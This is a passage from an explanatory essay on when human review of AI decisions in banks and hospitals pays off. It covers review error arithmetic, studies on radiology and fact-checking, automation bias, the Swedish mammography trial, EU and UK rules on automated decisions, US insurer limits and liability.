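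The last human steps may also attract the most effort to automate them. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which automated tasks generate data that make further automation easier. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, as in the O-ring model, investment flows towards the tasks where data are scarce, because those tasks hold back the rest. This makes the remaining human step both valuable and worth automating. Under the paper's assumptions, such an economy always approaches full automation eventually.

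The last human tasks could take a long time to disappear. Farboodi and colleagues find that the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power law, falling quickly at first and then very slowly. If the share were one divided by the number of years, for instance, it would be 10% after 10 years and still 1% after 100. An observer in the middle of this process could easily mistake it for a plateau.

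A long pause in automation can also be mistaken for a stable end state. Gans and Goldfarb show that firms may have to automate several tasks together to gain anything, even if AI improves smoothly. A bank could therefore keep the same people in the same roles for years while its models got better, and then remove several roles at once.

### What human oversight costs

The models above mostly count the work people do themselves. In a bank or hospital, people also spend time checking what the AI has done. According to one widely repeated figure, this human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the cost of running a banking agent. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, uses the figure to argue that banks should match human approval to risk.

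The figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which makes a narrower claim. For an agent doing one customer service task in banking, tokens make up 20 to 25% of variable costs, which rise with each task the agent does. That share excludes the fixed costs of computing infrastructure and of the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey does not say how many banks or agents it examined, so the figure is best read as a consultancy's estimate for one kind of work.

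If it is even roughly right, cheaper AI makes human review a larger share of the total cost. Suppose an agent's variable costs are £75 for oversight and £25 for tokens. If tokens become 13 times cheaper and nothing else changes, the total falls by only 23%, and oversight rises to 97% of it. Almost all further savings would then have to come from reducing human review.

Banks can reduce human review without removing people altogether. McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review only 10 to 20% of an AI agent's runs when it opens customer accounts. In a later report, covered in The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*, McKinsey lists checking a sample of outputs instead of every one among several measures that could together cut costs by more than half. It warns that in regulated work, the decision to sample is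 about compliance and risk as well as efficiency.

The same report helps explain why banks still pay for so much checking. One bank required its AI to be accurate only 80% of the time and to give consistent answers 70% of the time. In the weakest published evaluation the report cites, about one run in four gave a different answer to the same input. At that level of reliability, reviewers have plenty to correct. As agents improve, reviewers will spend more of their time approving work that was already right, and McKinsey expects some workflows to need less oversight.

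Removing the last people may save only a modest amount, however. In McKinsey's illustration, the full cost of opening a bank account falls from between $50 and $150 per customer to between $10 and $30, with two to four teams of people still providing oversight. A bank that opens 100,000 accounts a year would save between $4 million and $12 million. Removing those teams as well could save at most another $1 million to $3 million, and less in practice because the AI would still cost something. One serious failure in the bank's checks on criminals could cost more than that, so the bank might reasonably keep the teams.

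Adding oversight to the toy calculation shows when stopping at partial automation makes sense. At *k* = 0.01, the firm paid 1 for AI and 1 for labour. Suppose it also pays 5 to have someone check every case, for a total of 7. Without any people, it would pay only 0.5, saving 6.5, but 2% of cases would go wrong. Assuming, generously, that the checker would have caught all of those errors, keeping people is cheaper when the average error costs more than about three times as much as having a person handle a whole case.

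A wrongly formatted letter costs less than that, but a missed tumour costs far more. The economic case for keeping a person is therefore strong for many decisions in medicine and finance, more because mistakes are expensive than because the last gains in accuracy are. The case weakens if the AI makes fewer mistakes or the person catches fewer of them.

A firm will count only the mistakes it pays for, and a bank pays for few of its wrongful loan refusals. The bank could therefore profit from removing the credit officer even if the harm to applicants was greater than her salary.

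## What human review adds and when it stops helping

Even when mistakes are expensive, paying someone to check an AI's work is justified only if the checking reduces mistakes. A reviewer corrects some of the AI's errors but also overturns some correct answers. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors for her to correct and more correct answers for her to overturn, so a reviewer who once improved the results can start to make them worse, even if she is as careful as before.

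### When review does more good than harm

Suppose an AI gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of those errors, and she wrongly overrides a share *o* of the correct outputs. The error rate after her review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

where *e*(1 − *c*) is the errors she misses and (1 − *e*)*o* is the errors she adds. This is lower than *e* only if she corrects more errors than she adds:

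*e* · *c* > (1 − *e*) · *o*

Suppose she catches 80% of errors and wrongly overrides 0.5% of correct outputs, or one in 200. Over 10,000 cases, her effect depends on how good the AI is:

| AI error rate | AI errors | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 49 | 89 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 |

The reviewer more than halves the number of errors when she checks the weaker AI, but raises it from 50 to 60 when she checks the better one. The errors she corrects and the errors she introduces balance when the AI's error rate is *e* = *o*/(*c* + *o*), where *c* is the share of the AI's errors she corrects and *o* is the share of its correct decisions she wrongly overrides. Here that rate is about 0.62%.

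Better reviewing lowers that balance point. If she wrongly overrode only one correct output in 1,000, she would remain useful until the AI's error rate fell to about 0.12%. A bank might try to reduce wrong overrides by requiring a colleague to approve each override, but that would probably also stop some justified ones.

The condition counts errors, which works only if both kinds cost the same. Otherwise, each side has to be multiplied by the cost of its errors. A bank that loses ten times as much from a missed fraud as from a blocked genuine payment would still want the reviewer at an AI error rate of 0.5%, provided the errors she catches are mostly missed frauds.

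Weighing errors by the harm they cause can reverse a conclusion about whether AI helps. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists assessed 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, with and without AI support. With AI, they raised 71 fewer false alarms but missed 23 more cancers. AI therefore helped if all errors count equally, but did harm if missing a cancer is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, which most patients would probably say it is.

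Few organisations know their own *c* and *o*. Utah's prescription pilot publishes how often physicians disagreed with the AI, but a disagreement can mean the physician caught an error or introduced one. Measuring *c* and *o* separately requires cases with known right answers. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and count how many the screeners report. A bank could do the same with loan files that contain deliberate mistakes.

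### People, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, or roughly 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

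When people were better than the AI, combining the two beat either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so most of these experiments resemble human review.

In one experiment, an AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks, but human review lowered accuracy on one and raised it on the other. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so their overrides led to four fewer correct answers per 100 than the AI alone would have given. When identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

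These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, many of the participants were students or online workers, and the results varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital. Two findings are still relevant to regulated work. The losses occurred in tasks where people chose among set options, as a loan officer does, while tasks such as writing showed a small gain that could have been due to chance. Showing people an explanation of the AI's output also made no significant difference, which casts doubt on the assumption behind the FDA's exemption for decision support, that a doctor who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it independently.

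In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Five experienced chest specialists set the standard for judging accuracy. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates towards the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and got worse when the AI was uncertain.

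Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both assessments were based largely on the same image. If a faint shadow raises both the radiologist's and the AI's estimates of the chance of disease, a radiologist who treats those estimates as separate evidence counts the shadow twice.

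Access to the clinical history, which the AI lacked, brought the radiologists' assessments about 4% closer to the specialists' standard. A perfect combination of their judgement and the AI's would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists. But the radiologists' advantage comes from information that a hospital could eventually give to the AI, so it is a weak reason to expect partial automation to last. The AI was also an image classifier from 2019, much less capable than current models.

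Language models can lose even more of their advantage when a person uses them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only the usual reference material scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little, and written cases are tidier than real ones.

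### What changes with a better model

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides the clearest recent evidence, from a study of fact-checking. In 2024, 1,501 Americans recruited online judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, and they could search the web. The researchers used the 45,030 answers to calculate how often people were right at each level of AI confidence.

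An August 2026 revision used those measurements to predict the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. The table gives the share of statements classified correctly.

| Arrangement | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything after seeing the AI's assessment | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best split between AI and people | 75.7% | 86.7% |

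Giving people the final say added 0.8 percentage points with GPT-4o but would subtract 3.4 with Sol, even though the people are no worse at the task than before. The review condition predicts this pattern.

The Sol figures assume that people would respond to a confident Sol as they did to an equally confident GPT-4o. If they trusted Sol more, they would overturn fewer of its correct answers. The participants were also amateurs, and a professional fact-checker would probably add more. Sol is probably more accurate than the table suggests, because the researchers examined 20 of its apparent errors and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

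People might learn to use AI better. Correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points. Moehring told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that one way forward is to train people to weigh AI predictions properly, which he considers hard. The other is to train AI to focus on what people do not already look at, even if that makes it less accurate on its own. Either could keep human review useful for longer, but a company that sells AI has little reason to make its product less accurate unless its customers insist on keeping a human reviewer.

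### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

A reviewer can only catch errors she looks for. Automation bias therefore lowers *c*, and experiments suggest the effect can be large. In one that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

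These figures show that experience gives only partial protection. They do not predict how often radiologists go wrong at work, because no AI in clinical use is wrong 30% of the time and no patient's health depended on the answers.

An AI can also mislead readers by failing to mark something. In a small study of ten British breast-screening readers, the typical reader found 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when working without it, but only 39% when working with it. A hospital that estimated *c* from its radiologists' unaided performance would therefore have greatly overestimated it.

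Training may not solve the problem. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them suggestions with deliberate errors. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse.

People can trust a machine too much and too little within the same job. The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain it was true than when the model was most uncertain, yet they still overruled its confident assessments too often. Reviewers who hurry in this way miss some of the model's errors and introduce others by overruling it when it is right.

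In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such problems are hard to eliminate through design. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. The operator also keeps whatever tasks the designers could not automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. She has to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest, but she has had little recent practice. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour.

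If an AI is wrong once in 10,000 cases and a reviewer checks 50 a day, she will meet an error about once in a working year and is unlikely to be looking for it. The share of errors she catches, *c*, probably falls as the AI improves, so review stops helping at a higher AI error rate than a calculation with a fixed *c* suggests. If *c* drops from 80% to 40% in the earlier example, the balance point rises from 0.62% to 1.2%.

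People who review cases one at a time can also miss a failure that affects all of them. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated the model independently. Researchers then compared its alerts with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could dismiss a false alert, but they had no alert to review when the model missed a case. To find such a failure, a hospital has to monitor results across many patients, which it can do whether or not a person approves each case.

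### Whether using AI erodes skill

If people are kept partly as a backup, they have to be able to do the work when the AI is unavailable. The best-known evidence that this ability may decline comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. It covered four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. According to Sánchez's summary, the researchers looked only at examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648.

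A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the study's design leaves other explanations open. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and it covered only two three-month periods. The patients may have differed between those periods, especially if doctors began using the software on the patients they most suspected of having adenomas. The effect remained after adjusting for known differences between patients, but the adjustment could not account for unrecorded ones.

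A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
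|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly differently after the AI than before it. The results are compatible with a modest loss but not with one as large as the Polish study found, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The Norwegian study had no comparison group, and three of its inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors may also have gained skill from practice over the two years, which would have hidden a loss from using AI.

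The studies may also be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients during the second period, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Even a temporary loss would matter to a hospital whose software fails suddenly, because its doctors, like the Polish ones, would have had no break from AI. The hospital could test how well its doctors would cope by scheduling some sessions without AI and tracking what they find.

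### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

Dividing cases by the AI's confidence avoids much of the harm from unnecessary overrides. Suppose the AI with a 2% error rate can divide its 10,000 cases into 9,000 it is confident about, which contain 18 errors, and 1,000 it is unsure about, which contain 182. As before, the reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly overrides 0.5% of correct outputs.

| Arrangement | Errors in the 9,000 | Errors in the 1,000 | Total |
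|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 18 | 182 | 200 |
| Review everything | 49 | 40 | 89 |
| Review only the 1,000 | 18 | 40 | 58 |

Reviewing only the uncertain cases leaves fewer errors than reviewing everything and takes a tenth of the work. But no person sees the 18 confident errors. If those are missed tumours and the errors the reviewer adds are unnecessary appointments, the hospital may still prefer to review everything.

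Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested a split of this kind on new participants. GPT-4o decided alone when it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest. The split got 74.9% of statements right, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% when people decided everything with the AI's help. When the AI rated a statement as about equally likely to be true or false, people judged it correctly about 62% of the time, so they were adding information.

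Showing people the AI's assessment of the cases assigned to them raised overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Almost all of the benefit came from assigning each case to the right decision-maker. The radiology experiment suggests the same, since the best arrangement there would send most patients either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone.

A way of dividing decisions between people and AI that works in one place may fail in another. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers calibrated forecasters, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. It proves that any fixed rule for turning their forecasts into decisions will sometimes do worse than the least accurate forecaster, unless the rule in effect always follows the same forecaster. This holds even when forecasters are highly confident. A hospital therefore has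 to test its rule on its own patients.

Splitting also changes how people judge the cases they still see. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists had caught 61% of the cancers among the reader study's 758 mammograms and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. When radiologists in the study read the same mammograms without AI, they caught 81% of the cancers but correctly cleared only 67% of the healthy women. The study had no consequences for patients, which may explain part of the difference. But half the women in the study had cancer, and radiologists may flag more scans, healthy ones included, when cancer is more common. An AI that removes the plainly healthy scans also raises the share of cancers among those left, so a hospital would have to measure *c* and *o* again after introducing the split.

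### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening is a natural place to try case splitting. In many countries, two radiologists read every mammogram, although most show no sign of cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week in a system that has too few radiologists and expects more patients.

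*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

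| Result | With AI | Ordinary screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% fewer readings. The trial is strong evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two radiologists for most women, because it was large and randomised, took place in a real screening programme, and followed the women long enough to count the cancers screening had missed.

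The gain from 73.8% to 80.5% came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The number of cancers that appeared between screenings fell by 12%, but the result is statistically compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Some of the extra cancers found may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial did not measure this or deaths from breast cancer, so its results do not yet show how much the women benefited. It also tested the risk scores and the markings together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

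At least one radiologist read every scan in the trial, so it did not test AI that clears women without human review. If one of the usual two readers must always remain, the number of readings can fall by at most half, and the trial had already cut it by 44%. Saving much more work would require letting the AI clear some scans by itself.

### Letting AI clear cases alone

Norwegian records suggest how many cancers would be missed if an AI cleared the lowest-risk mammograms. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* applied an AI to 13,896 past mammograms, including 1,254 from women with breast cancer, and scored each from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. Those scored 1 made up 22% of the total and included 26 of the cancers. Radiologists had found only three of those 26 at screening, so letting the AI clear these mammograms would have missed three cancers that radiologists caught. The other 23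 were found later, after radiologists had also missed them at screening.

If the AI had cleared every scan with a score of 5 or below, it would have missed 15 (1.6%) of the 949 cancers that radiologists found. About 58% of the women without cancer had scores in that range. A programme that finds six cancers per 1,000 women could therefore automate more than half of its readings and miss roughly one additional cancer per 10,000 women screened. It could probably find more cancers than it missed this way if radiologists spent the time saved on high-risk scans. These are estimates from old scans at a single threshold, and a programme would need a trial to confirm them.

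AI might even do better than the person it replaced. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* covers 115,973 cases. AI alone found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. It would also have recalled 6.5% of women for further tests, while the human reader recalled 5.5%. Many screening programmes would probably accept five to six extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

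Some systems, such as Oxipit's chest X-ray software, already clear patients without human review. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Plesner and colleagues ran that software on the X-rays of 1,529 Danish hospital patients. It flagged 99% of the abnormal X-rays but cleared only 120 patients, or 8%. Most patients in the study had something wrong with them, so there were few for the software to clear. Breast screening offers much more scope for automatic clearance because nearly everyone screened is healthy.

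Some hospitals in England use software called DERM to assess magnified photographs of suspicious moles. Where a hospital lets it work autonomously, DERM can discharge patients whose moles it considers benign without a dermatologist looking at the photographs. Such systems often have impressive figures for the share of discharged patients who turn out to be healthy, but if 5% of patients have cancer, a system that discharged everyone would be right 95% of the time. The share of cancers that a system wrongly discharges is more informative, but measuring it requires following up patients who have already gone home.

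### Partial overall, automatic for most cases

A service that splits its cases between AI and people can be partially automated as a whole but fully automated for most of the people it serves. In the fact-checking study, the best split with GPT-4o sent 45.5% of statements to people. The best split with Sol would send 13.9%, so the AI would settle about 86% alone.

People contribute less in the second arrangement, even per statement checked. With GPT-4o, the split gained one more correct answer for about every 19 statements that people checked. With Sol, it would gain one for roughly every 40, because people are barely better than the AI on most of the statements it still refers to them. Participants took an average of 47 seconds per statement, so each extra correct answer with Sol would take about half an hour of human work. That may be well worth doing for a cancer diagnosis but far too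 much work for a claim on social media.

The rule for dividing the statements was the same both times, and only the AI changed. An organisation could keep such a rule for years and truthfully report that people still decide the uncertain cases, even as the number of those cases fell towards zero.

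## Laws, liability and moral reasons for keeping a person in the decision

A bank or hospital may have to keep a person in a decision even after that person no longer improves it. The law may require it, and the firm may want someone to share the blame when things go wrong. Many people also think that humans should make some decisions however good the machines are. These reasons depend less on the AI's error rate than the case for human review does, so they might keep automation partial for longer.

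### The European ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Firms can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the outcome and ask for a human to step in.

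Article 22 therefore often guarantees human involvement only on request. If the electrician consented to an automated decision, a bank could let its agent refuse the van loan and would have to involve a credit officer only if the electrician complained.

The word "solely" leaves another gap, which Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes as a long-standing concern. A lender could have a clerk glance at a credit score and argue that a human had decided, while the agency that produced the score argued that it had only supplied a number. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed part of this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score, and SCHUFA would explain its method only in outline. The court held in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) that producing the score is itself an automated decision if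 the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency, and not just the lender, must then comply with Article 22, as Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

Under the ruling, the score's influence on the result matters more than whether a human is present. The court did not decide whether the same reasoning covers a bank's own AI, but a bank whose officer accepts nearly every recommendation has reason to worry that it does. Records of the officer overruling the AI would help show that she makes the decisions, but if the AI is better at them than she is, many of those overrides will be mistakes.

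In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 to let firms treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was moving away from the general ban. The Council, which represents the member governments, removed the change from an early draft of its position, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its full position in October 2026, but White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the European Parliament has yet to agree its own. Article 22 therefore still applies as before, though negotiators could reopen it.

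### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, Article 14, is less demanding than its reputation. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Providers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, but Article 14 does not set a test for whether they resist it.

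Article 14 requires a person to approve each case only in remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though this rule has exceptions for policing and border control. For other uses, the oversight must suit the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy. A lender could probably meet Article 14 with a human on the loop, but Article 22 would still apply to its refusals.

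Article 14 also does not yet apply. It was due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment published that July, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including many medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028. The amendment gives practical reasons for the delay, mainly that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

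Systems already in use on those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that launches a credit model in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 14 as long as it makes no significant change to the model's design. This gives the bank a reason to keep an old model even when a newer one might be easier to oversee.

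### Britain's move from a ban to safeguards

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. A firm may now fully automate most types of significant decision if it tells the people affected, listens to their objections, provides human intervention on request and lets them contest the result.

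A stricter rule still applies to decisions based "entirely or partly" on special category data, such as health or ethnicity, according to Chambers and Partners' *Key provisions of the Data Use and Access Act 2025*. This rule could hurt the electrician, because it makes a decision that ignores the illness easier to automate. An agent can refuse the loan on its own because of four months without income. But if it reads a doctor's letter and makes allowance for the illness, it is using health data, so the bank needs explicit consent, another narrow legal ground or a person in the decision.

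None of these rules applies if a person has a meaningful part in the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, defines meaningful involvement in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). A decision counts as solely automated when it has no meaningful human involvement. That involvement must be active, not a token gesture, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*.

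Many firms may be making solely automated decisions without knowing it. The ICO spoke to 30 employers that used automated recruitment and concluded that many of them probably were, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common this is, but the finding shows that a firm's own description of its human in the loop is weak evidence that a person is making the decision.

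### American limits on denying care

Some American states have gone further than Europe on one type of decision, an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. Under a California law in force since January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may do that, after considering the patient's own circumstances. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making such refusals "wholly or partly". Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial personally and use independent judgement from July 2026.

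These laws restrict refusals much more than approvals. An insurer can let AI approve every straightforward request and send the rest to a doctor, because only a person may refuse care. This case splitting by outcome makes sense if a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval. Since insurers approve most requests, most could go through without a person.

Requiring a doctor to decide a claim does not guarantee that she reads it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out claims where the treatment did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches, so a doctor had formally decided every case. Cigna disputed the account and said the reviews took place after patients had received their treatment. Arizona requires doctors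 to use independent judgement, which addresses this problem directly, but someone has to check whether they comply.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal those laws, so insurers would take a large legal risk by ignoring them.

### Who pays for a mistake

Liability makes firms pay for mistakes but lets them decide whether to take the risk. In American medicine, a patient who sues her doctor generally has to show that the doctor departed from the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor would have done. In a 2019 article in *JAMA*, Price, Gerke and Cohen examined what this rule implies when an AI advises the doctor. The table covers the cases in which the patient is harmed.

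| The AI's advice | What the doctor does | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, which is right | Ignores it | Yes |
| Standard care, which is wrong for this patient | Follows it | No |
| Unusual care, which is right | Ignores it | No |
| Unusual care, which is wrong | Follows it | Yes |

A doctor's legally safest course is to provide standard care whatever the AI advises. This discourages her from following the AI when its advice is better than standard care. The incentive would weaken if courts came to regard following good AI advice as part of competent care.

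Juries may also punish doctors for disagreeing with an AI that turns out to be right. In a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues told mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI. The share was 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed and 50% when the AI had also missed it. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to agree with the AI, which makes her less useful as a check on it.

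If no clinician sees the AI's output, the patient has no doctor's judgement to challenge. Someone whose retinal screen wrongly comes back clear could still sue the clinic for choosing or running the system badly, or the manufacturer for selling a defective product. An American manufacturer that adequately warns doctors usually has no separate duty to warn patients, but that defence is hard to use when no doctor is involved.

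A new EU directive treats software as a product, so injured people can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It covers injury and damaged property but not purely financial losses, so it would not help someone whose bank wrongly refused a loan.

When a developer accepts responsibility for an autonomous system, as the maker of IDx-DR does, the clinic has less need for a doctor to bear the risk. The company that can improve the software also pays for its errors. Suppose an AI injures one patient in 10,000 and each injury costs £100,000 in compensation. The developer's liability is then £10 per patient. If a doctor could prevent nearly all of those injuries for £8 per patient, keeping her would save money. If the AI improved to one injury in 100,000, the liability would fall to £1 per patient, less than the cost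 of her review.

Fear of liability can delay automation, but the delay should shorten as AI improves, if insurers and courts notice the improvement. A legal requirement for a doctor's signature would remain until someone changed it, even if AI improved.

### The human as a formality

The policy researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and others ask for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that they all rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests people do badly. He also thinks the policies make things worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who supervises it. Before agencies adopt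 an algorithm, he would require them to present evidence that their proposed oversight works and let the public review that evidence.

That official may also take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A person with little control over the technology protects it by absorbing the blame. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators took much of the blame for failing to notice an open valve, but a control-room light showed only whether the system had ordered the valve to close, not whether it had closed.

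Defenders of human involvement can accept most of this and still want a named person. Someone denied a loan or a treatment needs to be able to ask why, present facts the machine did not have, and reach somebody who can change the result. Appeals against American insurers suggest how much this can matter. According to the health research organisation KFF, patients in private Medicare plans appealed about 12% of refusals to authorise care in 2023, and about 82% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the refusals that were not appealed may have been wrong less often.

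This is a good argument for having a person hear appeals, but a weaker one for having a person sign every decision. Accountability does not require a signature on each case. Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, a named manager is responsible for part of a firm but is not expected to see individual loans. Lawyers writing on Mondaq expect regulators and the public to hold such managers responsible for the AI their firms choose. They also warn that having a human in the loop does not fix a badly designed system.

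The main problem with relying on appeals is that nearly nine in ten of those refusals went unchallenged. People who are very ill or do not understand the decision may be the least able to fight it. A careful review before the refusal would help them more than a right to complain afterwards, but they would not get that review from someone who signs off in a hurry.

Attaching a person's name to a decision can also lead people to expect more redress than they can get. Utah's promise to Doctronic's named prescribers protects them from becoming moral crumple zones, but a patient who sees a doctor's name on the prescription may wrongly assume that the doctor is accountable for it in the usual way.

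### Tasks people may want to keep

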